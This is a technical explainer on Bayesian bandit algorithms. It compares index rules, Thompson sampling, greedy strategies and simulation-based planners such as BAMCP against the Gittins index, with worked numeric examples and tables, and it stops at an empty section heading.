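Information-directed sampling weighs each arm's expected regret against how much a pull would reveal about which arm is best. Bayes-UCB pulls the arm with the highest posterior quantile. The one-step index overstates the true index by about 15 per cent and the three-step index by about 4 per cent, yet the extra regret is under one success in a thousand pulls, because an error that raises every arm's index by a similar amount hardly changes their order.

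This cancellation does not occur when the alternative is a known arm. At γ = 0.75, an untried arm has a one-step index of 0.667 and a true index of 0.621. If the known arm has a mean reward of 0.65, the optimistic rule wrongly chooses the untried arm, which reduces the expected total discounted reward by about 0.06 from the optimal 2.60.

#### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws one value of θ from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. In the example, the initially untried arm still has a 36 per cent chance of beating 0.4, and so of being pulled, after one failure, 22 per cent after two and 13 per cent after three. Thompson sampling has good long-run regret because it never commits permanently to one arm.

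Thompson sampling takes no account of γ or of how many pulls remain. With one pull left and a choice between an untried arm and an arm with a known success probability of 0.58, it still picks the untried arm 42 per cent of the time, even though no later pull can use what it learns. This helps explain why the greedy rule beat Thompson sampling in all three settings of the trial results. The comparison is a little harsh on Thompson sampling, because Villar and colleagues used a damped version that starts out close to equal randomisation.

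#### Posterior quantiles

Bayes-UCB has a closer tie to the Gittins index than its origins suggest. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, considers arms whose rewards and beliefs follow normal distributions. If the belief about an arm's mean reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its index is

ν = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(γ) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

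where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 2.33 at γ = 0.99. The index is thus close to the value that the arm's true mean exceeds with probability 1−γ. A very patient player would gain so much from an arm better than the fee that the break-even fee has to be one the arm is very unlikely to beat.

The proof bounds the index from above and below. The upper bound comes from assuming that the first pull reveals the arm's true mean. The lower bound comes from a player who explores for a fixed number of pulls, which grows only as the square of log(1/(1−γ)), and then commits. As γ approaches 1, this exploration becomes negligible compared with the play that follows, and the bounds converge.

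Russo stresses that the equivalence is asymptotic and leaves other reward distributions, such as the Bernoulli, as an open question. For Bernoulli arms at γ = 0.99, the 0.99-quantile is still well above the index, at 0.99 versus 0.870 for Beta(1, 1), 0.90 versus 0.701 for Beta(1, 2), and 0.785 versus 0.567 for Beta(1, 3). Unlike the quantile, the index accounts for the noise in results and the time needed to gather them, so a rule that uses the quantile explores too much when the future is short relative to the noise.

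### Rules trained on simulated bandits

Another approach is to tune a flexible rule on simulated problems so that it earns as much as possible. *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues, 2020) does this for several families of rules. The simplest one that performs well, SoftElim, has one parameter and picks arms at random, choosing an arm less often as evidence against it accumulates. The paper's first test problem has 200 pulls and two arms, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in an unknown order.

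| Rule | Mean regret over 200 pulls |
|---|---|
| Gittins index, flat priors | 3.89 |
| SoftElim, tuned | 4.74 |
| Thompson sampling, flat priors | 5.47 |
| UCB1 (observed mean plus a bonus for few pulls) | 9.95 |
| Deep Q-learning | 16.81 |

The Gittins index's regret of 3.89 is not the best possible here, because the index assumes that each θ is drawn independently from a flat distribution, while in this problem the two probabilities always add up to 1. Bradt and colleagues proved that the greedy rule is optimal in this case if it starts from the right prior. Every pull of either arm then points to the better arm with probability 0.6, and a random-walk calculation like the one for eight arms gives an expected regret of about 2.5, more than a third below the index's.

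A more flexible rule can recover some of this loss. Kveton and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one pull to the next, first on games of 20 pulls and then on games of 200. It outperformed the Gittins index on the two-arm problem. When they drew the success probabilities from flat priors instead, the index was optimal and outperformed the network, which still outperformed Thompson sampling.

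In another problem with 3 to 24 arms, only two arms could be the best. The network learned to pull only those two, so its regret did not grow with the number of arms. It did not learn to use a third arm whose results would have revealed the most about which of the two was better.

The problems a rule is trained on act as a kind of prior, and the rule does worse when that prior is wrong. On ten arms with mostly low success probabilities, SoftElim had a regret of about 30 after training on similar problems and about 50 after training on arms with mostly high success probabilities.

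Kveton and colleagues report that tuning SoftElim took about 20 seconds and that computing the Gittins indices took almost two days. But Edwards's program computed 5,151 indices in just over four minutes, so the two days were probably due more to the implementation, or to adapting the index to a fixed horizon, than to the index itself.

Newer work trains transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the best arm from a record of past pulls and rewards. In theory, with unlimited training data and a large enough network, this produces Thompson sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens in practice by checking two properties that any such Bayesian rule must have. First, the order of past results should not matter, so for Bernoulli arms only the counts of successes and failures should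 affect the choice. Second, updating on results drawn from the rule's own predictions should leave its choice probabilities unchanged on average, just as a pull leaves the posterior mean unchanged on average.

The trained networks failed both tests on Bernoulli, normal and linear bandits, even where their regret was close to that of Thompson sampling. Forcing them to ignore order did not remove the failures. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a trained rule encodes anything like coherent beliefs. Because the training target is Thompson sampling, even perfect training would not produce the Bayes-optimal policy.

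### The case for greed with many arms

With many arms, the greedy rule can do well without correction. Overman and Bayati summarise a 2020 result of Bayati and colleagues for m arms with uniformly distributed success probabilities. The rule pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest observed average. Its regret over T pulls, averaged over the prior, grows roughly as m + T/m. The first term comes from trying every arm once. The second arises because the best of m arms has a success probability within about 1/m of 1, and the rule settles on an arm almost as good. With m near √T, the regret is of order √T, which is close to the best any rule can achieve.

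This is because the greedy rule discards bad arms without deliberate exploration. A poor arm soon fails often enough to fall behind, and when a good arm falls behind through bad luck, many others of nearly the same quality remain. The rule still locks onto one arm at times, but that arm is usually nearly optimal.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, extend this to a randomised version of greed. Their rule picks each arm with a probability proportional to exp(η × observed average), where η grows with time, so that the choice gradually becomes greedy. It keeps no measure of uncertainty, and they study it as a simplified model of how some language models learn from automatically checked answers. They prove the same m + T/m rate for it. In their simulations the number of arms decides the ranking:

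| Setting (uniform success probabilities) | Greedy on observed averages | Annealed softmax | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 arms, 50,000 pulls | 1,056 | 604 | 102 |
| 400 arms, 5,000 pulls | about the same as softmax | 398 | 444 |
| 2,000 arms, 50,000 pulls | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | 2,148 |

With 20 arms, the greedy rule settles on whichever arm succeeded in its single trial and loses ten times as much as Thompson sampling. With hundreds of arms, it loses slightly less than Thompson sampling. These simulations did not include an index rule, so they don't show whether the greedy rule can match the optimum.

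The greedy rule needs a supply of excellent arms. When Overman and Bayati drew success probabilities from distributions with fewer and fewer values near 1, the rule's regret with 50 arms rose ninefold, from 43 to 389. With 400 arms, it rose only from 266 to 613.

These results apply to a rule that must first try every arm, not to the posterior-mean rule with flat priors. The posterior-mean rule stops trying new arms once it finds one whose successes stay ahead of its failures. By the random-walk formula, it stays permanently with an arm of success probability θ > ½ with probability (2θ−1)/θ. Averaged over uniformly distributed arms, it settles on an arm with a success probability of about 0.81 after trying three or four, so having thousands more available makes no difference. Its regret over 5,000 pulls is roughly 900, more than twice that of the softmax rule with 400 arms.

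Overman and Bayati observe the same early commitment and correct it by changing the prior. They start every untried arm with a mean of 0.9 and the weight of a single observation. One failure then lowers an arm's mean to 0.45, so the rule switches to an untried arm, while one success raises it to 0.95, so the rule keeps pulling the same arm. With this prior, the posterior-mean rule clearly beats Thompson sampling at 5,000 pulls when there are at least 200 arms. At 50,000 pulls, it does worse than Thompson sampling for intermediate numbers of arms and better only with 2,000 arms.

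Real information about individual arms helps far more. In one test, each arm's prior mean equalled its true success probability and had the weight of four observations. With 400 arms and 5,000 pulls, the posterior-mean rule had a regret of 9.8, while every rule that did not start from the prior means had a regret above 150. Such accurate priors are unrealistic, so Overman and Bayati also added large errors to the prior means, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 2,000 arms and 50,000 pulls, the posterior-mean rule still had a regret of 177, against 1,166 for Thompson sampling. With 20 arms, the noisy priors hurt. The randomised version of the rule had a regret of 588, against 123 for Thompson sampling, because there were too few good arms to make up for those with misleading priors.

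## How does a simulation-based planner find the Bayes-optimal choice without an index?

A simulation-based planner starts from the current beliefs, simulates many possible futures, and pulls the arm whose futures had the highest reward on average. The rules in the previous section instead give each arm a score and pull the arm with the highest one. Because the planner doesn't need an index, it also works on problems that don't have one.

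### The belief tree

Bellman's equation treats the bandit as a decision problem whose states are beliefs, and a planner expands that problem into a tree. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, describe two kinds of node. At a decision node the player picks an arm, and the node's value is the highest value among the arms. At an outcome node the result is random, and the node's value is the probability-weighted average over the results.

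Take the earlier example of an arm that has failed its only trial. Its belief is Beta(1, 2), the alternative is a known arm paying 0.5, and at γ = 0.95 the uncertain arm is the right choice. Pulling the known arm changes no belief, so that branch is a copy of the whole tree one pull later. Pulling the uncertain arm leads to Beta(2, 2) with probability 1/3 and to Beta(1, 3) with probability 2/3. A second pull of the same arm gives four possible paths:

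| Results | Probability | Belief | Posterior mean | Value of keeping the better arm for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| success, success | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 12 |
| success, failure | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 10 |
| failure, success | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 10 |
| failure, failure | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 10 |

The values now pass back up the tree. At Beta(2, 2), another pull of the uncertain arm is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × (½ × 12 + ½ × 10) = 10.95, which is better than retiring to the known arm for 10. At Beta(1, 3), another pull is worth 0.25 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.75, so the player retires. At the root, the uncertain arm is therefore worth

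1/3 + 0.95 × (1/3 × 10.95 + 2/3 × 10) = 10.134

This is the gain of 0.134 from the two-success plan earlier. Pulling the known arm once and then trying the uncertain arm is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 10.134 = 10.127, almost as much as trying the uncertain arm immediately, because it delays the trial by only one pull.

Two levels were enough to find the right arm here, but the tree generally has to be much deeper. At γ = 0.95, a reward's weight stays above 0.01 until 90 pulls have passed. With two uncertain arms, each decision node has four successors, so there are 4^90, or about 10^54, histories of that length. All the planners below search a small part of this tree and differ in how they choose it.

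### Sparse sampling and its successors

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives an algorithm that needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state, the algorithm tries each of k actions C times, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth H. It sets the values at depth H to zero and works back up, averaging over the C samples of each action and taking the maximum over actions at each level.

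The tree has about (kC)^H nodes. Neither C nor H depends on the number of states, so the method gives a near-optimal action even when there are infinitely many, which makes it a natural candidate for belief trees. But to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 out of a possible 20 with two arms and γ = 0.95, the paper's formulas give a depth H of 248 and a C of about 1.6 × 10^15, for a tree of roughly 10^3,800 nodes. Kearns and colleagues prove that some exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions.

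Sampling also helps little on a Bernoulli bandit, where a pull has only two results. Listing both with their exact probabilities takes less computation than drawing three or more samples. Sparse sampling helps when one action can lead to many states.

Wang and colleagues' Bayesian sparse sampling applies the idea to belief trees but grows them unevenly. It repeatedly walks down from the root, using Thompson sampling to pick an arm at each decision node and adding a branch for that arm if none exists. At an outcome node, it adds a new result with a fixed probability ρ and otherwise follows an existing one. When the tree reaches its node limit, the algorithm values each leaf at its highest posterior mean times the number of pulls left. It then works back to the root, averaging at outcome nodes and taking the maximum at decision nodes. It values untried arms in the same way as leaves, so no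 arm is excluded just because Thompson sampling never picked it.

Thompson sampling thus only guides the search, and the lookahead chooses the arm. On five Bernoulli arms, this did little better than an evenly grown tree of the same size, but it did clearly better on problems with correlated arms.

*Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) replaces Thompson sampling with bounds. Its planner, BFS3, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. At each step down the tree, it follows the arm with the highest upper bound, then the sampled outcome whose bounds are furthest apart, giving more weight to outcomes sampled more often. Each new outcome tightens the bounds on the nodes above it.

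The limits start out very loose. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, no belief can be worth more than 20, so the known arm in the example starts with an upper limit of 0.5 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.5, almost twice its true value. Guez and colleagues, who ran BFS3 to compare it with their own planner, BAMCP, tuned the starting upper limit separately for each test problem. They also point out that when every reward is many steps away, the upper limits are uninformative until the tree reaches that depth, even if a simulation has already found the reward.

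For every simulated step, BFS3 also draws a fresh set of unknown probabilities from the belief at that point in the tree. With two arms, five samples per arm, a depth of 15 and 1,000 trajectories, one real decision can take up to 150,000 draws. Each draw takes little compute with Beta beliefs, but may need a long computation when the belief has no simple formula.

### BAMCP, step by step

BAMCP replaces the limits with averages and draws the unknown probabilities only once per simulation. It chooses arms inside the search tree with UCT, a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006.

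1. Draw a success probability θ for each uncertain arm from its current Beta belief. Keep these values until the simulation ends.
2. Start at the root. At each node already in the tree, pick the arm with the highest Q + c·√(log N / Nₐ). Here Q is the average return so far from pulling that arm at that node, N is the number of earlier visits to the node, and Nₐ is how many of those visits picked the arm. An untried arm goes first.
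3. Produce a success with probability θ and otherwise a failure, and move to the node for that result.
4. On reaching a node that is not yet in the tree, add it. From there, let a simple rule pick the arms until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. This last stretch is called a rollout.
5. For every node on the path, add up the discounted rewards from that node onwards, and include the total in the average Q of the arm picked there.

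When the simulation budget runs out, the planner pulls the arm with the highest Q at the root, ignoring the bonus. It then updates its real belief with the result and begins again from there.

The constant c sets how readily the search returns to arms that look worse. For rewards of at most 1, Guez and colleagues' convergence theorem suggests a c above 1/(1−γ), which is 20 in the example, but they used c = 3 throughout their standard tests.

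To make the trace easier to check by hand, we cut the game to four pulls, set c = 1 and let the rollout pick either arm at random. The pulls are weighted 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and 0.857. As before, the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the uncertain arm has the belief Beta(1, 2).

| Simulation | θ drawn | First pull | Rewards | Discounted total | Average, uncertain arm | Average, known arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
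| 1 | 0.62 | uncertain | 1, 0.5, 1, 0 | 2.378 | 2.378 | – |
| 2 | 0.15 | known | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.951 | 2.378 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.21 | uncertain | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.926 | 1.652 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 0.48 | uncertain | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.830 | 2.045 | 0.951 |

In the first simulation the root is new, so the rollout rule chooses the pull. The second simulation pulls the known arm because it is untried. Before the third, both arms have a bonus of √(log 2) = 0.83, and the uncertain arm scores 3.21 against 1.78 for the known arm. Its pull fails, and the search adds a node for Beta(1, 3). Before the fourth, the uncertain arm still scores higher, with 1.652 + 0.741 = 2.39 against 0.951 + 1.048 = 2.00. This time the pull succeeds, and the search adds a node for Beta(2, 2). The next simulation to reach that node will pull the known arm, since only the uncertain arm has been tried there.

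If the simulation budget ended here, the planner would wrongly pull the uncertain arm. Four pulls are too few to recover the 0.167 given up by trying it. Pulling the known arm four times is worth 1.85, but its average is only 0.951 because it comes from one simulation, in which the random rollout tried the uncertain arm twice and failed both times. As simulations accumulate, the bonus sends the search back to the known arm and the estimate improves.

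The averages also include returns from arms that the search tried only to learn about them. The effect of these returns shrinks as the search continues, because the rule picks the best-looking arm at each node more often, and the node's average then approaches the value of playing well from there on. Guez and colleagues prove that the value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal one. They also acknowledge that UCT treats each node as a bandit and chooses arms to earn reward, even though nobody collects the reward from a simulated pull. In theory, a rule that aims only to identify the best arm would fit the purpose better.

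### Why the tree needs no belief updates

One way to simulate a future is to update the belief after each simulated result and draw the next result from the new belief. BAMCP skips these updates and instead draws θ once at the root of each simulation, then keeps it fixed. The simulated player can still learn, because its choices depend on the results it has seen and not on θ itself.

The learning happens in the sorting of simulations among the nodes. Suppose the planner draws θ from Beta(1, 2) in 960 simulations and pulls the uncertain arm first in all of them. On average, the draws and results fall out like this:

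| θ drawn | Simulations | First pull succeeds | First pull fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 420 | 50 | 370 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 300 | 110 | 190 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 180 | 110 | 70 |
| above 0.75 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 960 | 320 | 640 |

High values of θ succeed more often, so they are over-represented among the 320 simulations that reach the success node. The values there follow Beta(2, 2) exactly, which is symmetric around its mean of 0.5. The density of Beta(1, 2) is 2(1−θ), and a simulation succeeds with probability θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product to integrate to 1 gives 6θ(1−θ), the density of Beta(2, 2). In the same way, the values in the 640 failures follow Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 0.25.

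Lemma 1 in Guez and colleagues' 2012 paper proves that the values of θ in the simulations reaching any node follow the posterior there, however arms are chosen from the simulated history. The proof works down the tree from the root, where the draws follow the current belief by construction. Suppose the simulations reaching some node follow the posterior there. The rule that picks the next arm uses the history and the stored averages but not θ, so the simulations that pull a given arm still follow that posterior. Each of them then succeeds with probability θ, so the density among those that succeed is multiplied by θ, just as in Bayes' rule. The simulations that arrive at the next node therefore follow the posterior for that node.

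Guez, Heess and colleagues later gave a shorter argument in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*. A history has the same probability whether one multiplies the probabilities of its results, updating the belief between them, or averages the history's probability over θ drawn once at the start. For example, two successes on the Beta(1, 2) arm have probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 by updating, and the average of θ² under Beta(1, 2) is also 1/6.

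The lemma requires the search to pick arms without using θ. Otherwise, a simulated player could pull the uncertain arm only in simulations with θ above 0.5 and average 0.54 per pull from the start. Guez and colleagues do allow rollouts beyond the tree to depend on the drawn values. This would overestimate the value of new nodes, for the same reason that the index bound with θ revealed is too high, but the error shrinks as the tree grows and search replaces the rollouts.

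Root sampling, or drawing at the root, comes from POMCP, a planner that David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010 for problems in which the player cannot fully observe the state. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014), root sampling needs one belief update per decision and a number of draws proportional to the number of simulations, while earlier planners need draws and updates at every simulated step. The amount of computation this saves depends on the belief, and is small for Beta beliefs. BAMCP also draws each θ only when a simulation first pulls that arm, so a simulation that pulls three of a thousand arms draws only three values of θ.

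### Planning on the posterior mean gives back the greedy rule

An even simpler method would be to fix θ at its posterior mean, 1/3 for Beta(1, 2), in every simulation. The uncertain arm's success probability would then stay at 1/3 after any history, even ten successes in a row. Trying it once and returning to the known arm would be worth 1/3 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.833, against 10 for never trying it. More simulations would only make the planner more likely to make the greedy choice.

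Learning has value because one result changes the probability of the next. If the planner draws θ once per simulation, the second pull has a 1/3 chance of success before the first pull and a 1/2 chance after a first success. If it fixes θ at the mean, or draws a new θ from the starting belief before every simulated pull, each pull succeeds with probability 1/3 regardless of the other results.

J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng's planner BEB keeps the posterior-mean model and adds a bonus to each action's reward. The bonus shrinks as the player tries that action more often. It makes up for some of the value that the posterior-mean model leaves out, but Guez and colleagues had to tune its size separately for each test problem to get good results.

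### What later planners changed

BAMCP's rollouts are a weak point. If the rollout picks either arm at random in the example, it earns an average of 0.417 per pull because it never uses the result of the first pull. Without a tree, the estimates at the root are 0.333 + 0.95 × 8.333 = 8.25 for the uncertain arm and 0.5 + 0.95 × 8.333 = 8.42 for the known one. The known arm leads by 0.167, the same margin as under the greedy rule. With random rollouts, the estimates include the value of learning only for the part of the future that the tree covers.

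*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes this problem in a harder version of the bandit, where the player must give up some reward to see the result of a pull. Even after one simulated arm has given ten large rewards out of ten, BAMCP's rollout is just as likely to pick the other arm. The planner therefore undervalued information and observed rewards far too rarely. The paper's version, BAMCP++, lets the rollout learn from the results within its own simulation. It also runs several rollouts from a new node before the tree rule takes over, so that one unlucky rollout cannot steer the search away from a good arm.

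Another weakness of BAMCP is that it stores a separate value for each history. "Success, failure" and "failure, success" both lead to Beta(2, 3), but the search has to learn that belief's value twice. Guez and colleagues tried merging such histories and found only a marginal improvement, because UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths.

Their later planner BAFA, from the paper with Heess, also shares value estimates between beliefs that are similar but not identical. It draws a small set of θ values at the start and describes each history by how probable it is under each θ. With θ values of 0.2 and 0.6, a success and a failure in either order have probabilities 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which rescale to weights of 0.4 and 0.6. BAFA estimates a history's value as a sum of learned numbers multiplied by these weights, so one simulation improves the estimates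 for many histories.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes BOP, a 2013 planner that grows its tree by calculation, whereas BAMCP uses random simulations. In the most promising part of the tree, BOP expands the leaf with the largest product of probability and discount weight. After one pull of the uncertain arm in the example, that product is 0.63 for the failure node and 0.32 for the success node, so BOP expands the failure node first, even though the uncertain arm is worth pulling again only after a success.

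Later papers have built on root sampling. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) extends it to problems where the player knows neither the rules nor the current state, and *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses BAMCP as the starting point for a planner that learns from past data.

### Why search at all?

There is little reason to use any of these planners for independent Bernoulli arms with geometric discounting. A planner runs thousands of simulations before each pull and may still choose wrongly, while a table of indices would give the right choice. Researchers test planners on such bandits because they can check the planners' choices against the index.

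The planners are useful when pulling one arm also gives information about another. Wang and colleagues attribute the index's limited use in reinforcement learning to the independence assumption, and *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors* (2017) notes that the index provably does not extend to most other bandit problems. BAMCP needs only a way to sample the unknown quantities from the current belief. If two arms have success probabilities that add up to 1, step 1 draws θ for one arm and assigns 1−θ to the other, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

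Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) tested BAMCP on a problem of this kind, using a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. The player meets one mushroom at a time, sees 22 features such as colour and odour, and either eats it or moves on. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and moving on gives 0 and no information. Eating has a positive expected reward only if the chance that the mushroom is edible is above 3/4. About 52 per cent are edible, so eating one at random gives −4.6 on average.

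A greedy player who starts with even odds for each mushroom never eats one, so they learn nothing and end with a total of 0. Eating a mushroom also gives evidence about others that resemble it, so a separate index for each mushroom could not guide the choice. BAMCP started with no examples and a general model that assumes only that mushrooms come in some unknown number of kinds. It chose its experiments well enough to finish with a positive total, while Thompson sampling with the same model did worse.

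## How fast does the planner's choice approach the optimum as simulations increase?

Nobody knows the best possible score in the mushroom problem, so that test shows only that BAMCP does better than some other methods. A Bernoulli bandit allows a stricter test because the Gittins index gives the optimal choice for every belief. We can count how often the planner's choice matches it.

### The test against the index

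Guez and colleagues used the same arms as the earlier map, a known arm with expected reward 0.5 and an uncertain arm with belief Beta(α, β), at γ = 0.95. For each pair (α, β), they ran BAMCP 50 times and recorded how often it chose the arm with the higher Gittins index. They made one grid of these results for each of four simulation counts and a fifth for the greedy rule.

The greedy grid is fixed, because extra computing time does not change a posterior mean, so the greedy rule stays wrong on the whole strip of beliefs marked out earlier. BAMCP converges towards the right choice there too, but slowly where the index is close to 0.5. Guez and colleagues single out Beta(17, 19), whose index is 0.5044. (With 50 runs, a share near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring beliefs mean little.)

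### How close the hard cases are

Guez and colleagues explain the slow convergence at Beta(17, 19) by comparing the values of the two arms. They value the uncertain arm at 0.5044/(1−γ) = 10.088 and the known arm at 0.5 + 0.95 × 10.088 = 10.0836, a difference of 0.0044.

The comparison's conclusion is right, but its first number, 10.088, is too high. By the definition of the index, that is the uncertain arm's value when the fallback yields 0.5044. Here the fallback yields 0.5, so 10.088 is an upper limit on the arm's value.

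Let V be the value of pulling the uncertain arm now and playing optimally afterwards. When that is the right choice, pulling the known arm first merely postpones it by one step and is worth 0.5 + 0.95V. The action gap is therefore

V − (0.5 + 0.95V) = 0.05 × (V − 10)

where 10 is the value of the known arm for ever. Since V is below 10.088, the gap is below 0.0044.

According to the map, the optimal plan from Beta(17, 19) is to keep pulling the uncertain arm until β − α reaches 3 and then retire. Summing over the ways β − α can reach 3 gives V = 10.0224 and an action gap of 0.0011. The same sum gives the plan a ratio R/D within 0.0001 of the published index, which is a good check on the arithmetic.

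The same calculation for some other beliefs gives:

| Belief | Right choice | Uncertain arm first | Known arm first | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | uncertain | 11.945 | 11.848 | 0.097 |
| Beta(1, 2) | uncertain | 10.251 | 10.238 | 0.013 |
| Beta(1, 3) | known | 9.818 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Beta(5, 7) | known | 9.9993 | 10 | 0.0007 |
| Beta(17, 19) | uncertain | 10.0224 | 10.0213 | 0.0011 |

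Beta(5, 7) is even harder than the case Guez and colleagues chose. The gap is small even at Beta(1, 2), where trying the uncertain arm adds 0.25 to the total, because of the factor 0.05 in the formula. When the uncertain arm is the right choice, pulling the known arm first only delays it by one step, so a planner that assumes good play afterwards gives the two options nearly equal values.

A rough estimate shows how many simulations are needed to detect such gaps. If a simulated player pulls the uncertain arm throughout, the randomness of the rewards gives the discounted total a standard deviation of √(0.25/(1−γ²)), or 1.6. Doubt about θ increases this and retiring early reduces it, so 1.6 is a fair middle figure. With N simulations of each arm, the difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 1.6 × √(2/N). This standard error equals the gap at about 260,000 simulations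 per arm if the gap is 0.0044, about four million at the actual 0.0011, about ten million at Beta(5, 7), and some tens of thousands at Beta(1, 2). Even with that many simulations, the better arm has the higher average only about 84 per cent of the time.

### How far ahead the search has to look

Those counts assume that every simulation already plays well after the first pull. Early in a search, simulations play poorly, which causes a systematic error that averaging doesn't remove.

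Suppose the search has worked out every possible future k pulls ahead and uses random rollouts to estimate the value of later pulls. From a belief with mean μ, a rollout that picks between the arms at random earns (0.5 + μ)/2 per pull on average. This is linear in μ, and no plan changes the expected posterior mean, so the rollouts add the same amount to both arms' estimates. The planner therefore chooses exactly as it would in a game that ended after k pulls.

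With a Beta(1, 2) belief, the known arm is still the right choice in a game of 14 pulls, and trying the unknown arm becomes worthwhile only with 15. At Beta(17, 19), it takes a little more than 30. A tree of 15 steps has 3^15, or about 14 million, distinct paths, since each step can be the known arm, a success or a failure. UCT is useful because it visits these paths unevenly, but their number explains why a simulation budget large enough to average out noise may still give the greedy answer. Rollouts that learn from their own results, as in BAMCP++, would need less depth.

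### What a wrong choice costs

The grid of agreement rates counts every disagreement with the index equally, but the disagreements that persist longest have the least effect on reward.

If the planner wrongly pulls the known arm, its belief stays as it was and it faces the same choice again. Suppose it picks the uncertain arm with probability q at each step, independently, and plays optimally once it has done so. Then it keeps a fraction

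q / (1 − γ(1−q))

of what the optimal policy gains over the known arm.

| Chance of trying the uncertain arm at each step | Share of the gain kept, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy rule) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

A planner that does no better than a coin toss at Beta(17, 19) loses about 0.001 out of a total of 10. The greedy rule makes the same mistake on every pull and loses the whole 0.022. At Beta(1, 2), such a planner loses 0.012 and the greedy rule loses 0.25.

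The opposite error, pulling the uncertain arm when the known one is better, loses the full action gap immediately. That gap is 0.18 at Beta(1, 3), but the planner needs few simulations to detect a gap that large. At Beta(5, 7), where the error is hard to avoid, the gap is 0.0007.

The formula depends on the errors being independent. If the planner errs because its tree is too shallow, the next decision starts from the same belief with the same budget and most likely repeats the error. Such a planner gets stuck on one arm, as the greedy rule does. So an agreement rate of 50 per cent on some belief is nearly harmless, while a rate of zero on the same belief loses all the reward that exploration could have gained. Reporting the reward lost would be more informative than reporting the agreement rate.

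Guez and colleagues also ran complete games on the eight-armed problem described earlier, with 50,000 simulations before each of 300 pulls. Each game therefore took 15 million simulations, although the same problem can be solved by looking up Gittins indices in a table.

More computing does not bring every planner closer to the optimum. In tests on small navigation problems with a fixed planning time per step, BAMCP improved steadily as its budget rose from 10 simulations towards 10,000. BEB, which adds a bonus to the posterior-mean model, could not use extra time. SBOSS, which draws several models from the belief and merges them optimistically, got worse with more samples because the merged model became too optimistic and made the player over-explore. On a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarding square, at one second per step, BAMCP collected 32.7 rewards on average, SBOSS 21.8, BFS3 10.4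 and BEB 10.

### What BAMCP's theorem promises

By Theorem 1 of Guez and colleagues, the estimated value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1−γ) of the Bayes-optimal value if the constant c in the search bonus is large enough. Here ε is the weight below which a simulation ignores further rewards. By the same theorem, the bias shrinks in proportion to log N/N, where N is the number of simulations.

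With ε = 0.01, each simulation runs for about 90 pulls and the value is guaranteed only to within 0.2, about 180 times the gap at Beta(17, 19). To guarantee an error below half that gap, ε must be about 0.00003 and the simulations must run for about 200 pulls. In practice a shorter cut-off would be enough, since it removes nearly the same rewards from both arms.

Guez and colleagues tried only constants far below the 20 that the theorem suggests for this problem. They usually used c = 3, and they got similar results with 0.5, 1 and 5 on the navigation problems.

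There is a good practical reason for a small c. Under the UCT rule, a worse arm keeps receiving visits until its bonus falls to about the size of its disadvantage Δ. This happens after roughly c² ln N/Δ² visits. Each of those visits lowers the node's average. Spread over N visits, the shortfall is about c² ln N/(NΔ), which has the form that the theorem states. The table applies the selection rule to the node Beta(1, 3), where the uncertain arm is worse by 0.18, taking the values of both arms as already accurate:

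| Visits to the node | c = 3: visits to the worse arm | c = 3: shortfall | c = 20: visits to the worse arm | c = 20: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.02 | 40% | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.0006 | 8% | 0.015 |

Similar nodes lie below both arms at the root, so part of this error cancels. But with c = 20, the shortfall at a single node after a million visits is still more than ten times the gap at Beta(17, 19).

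### The flaw in the 2006 proof

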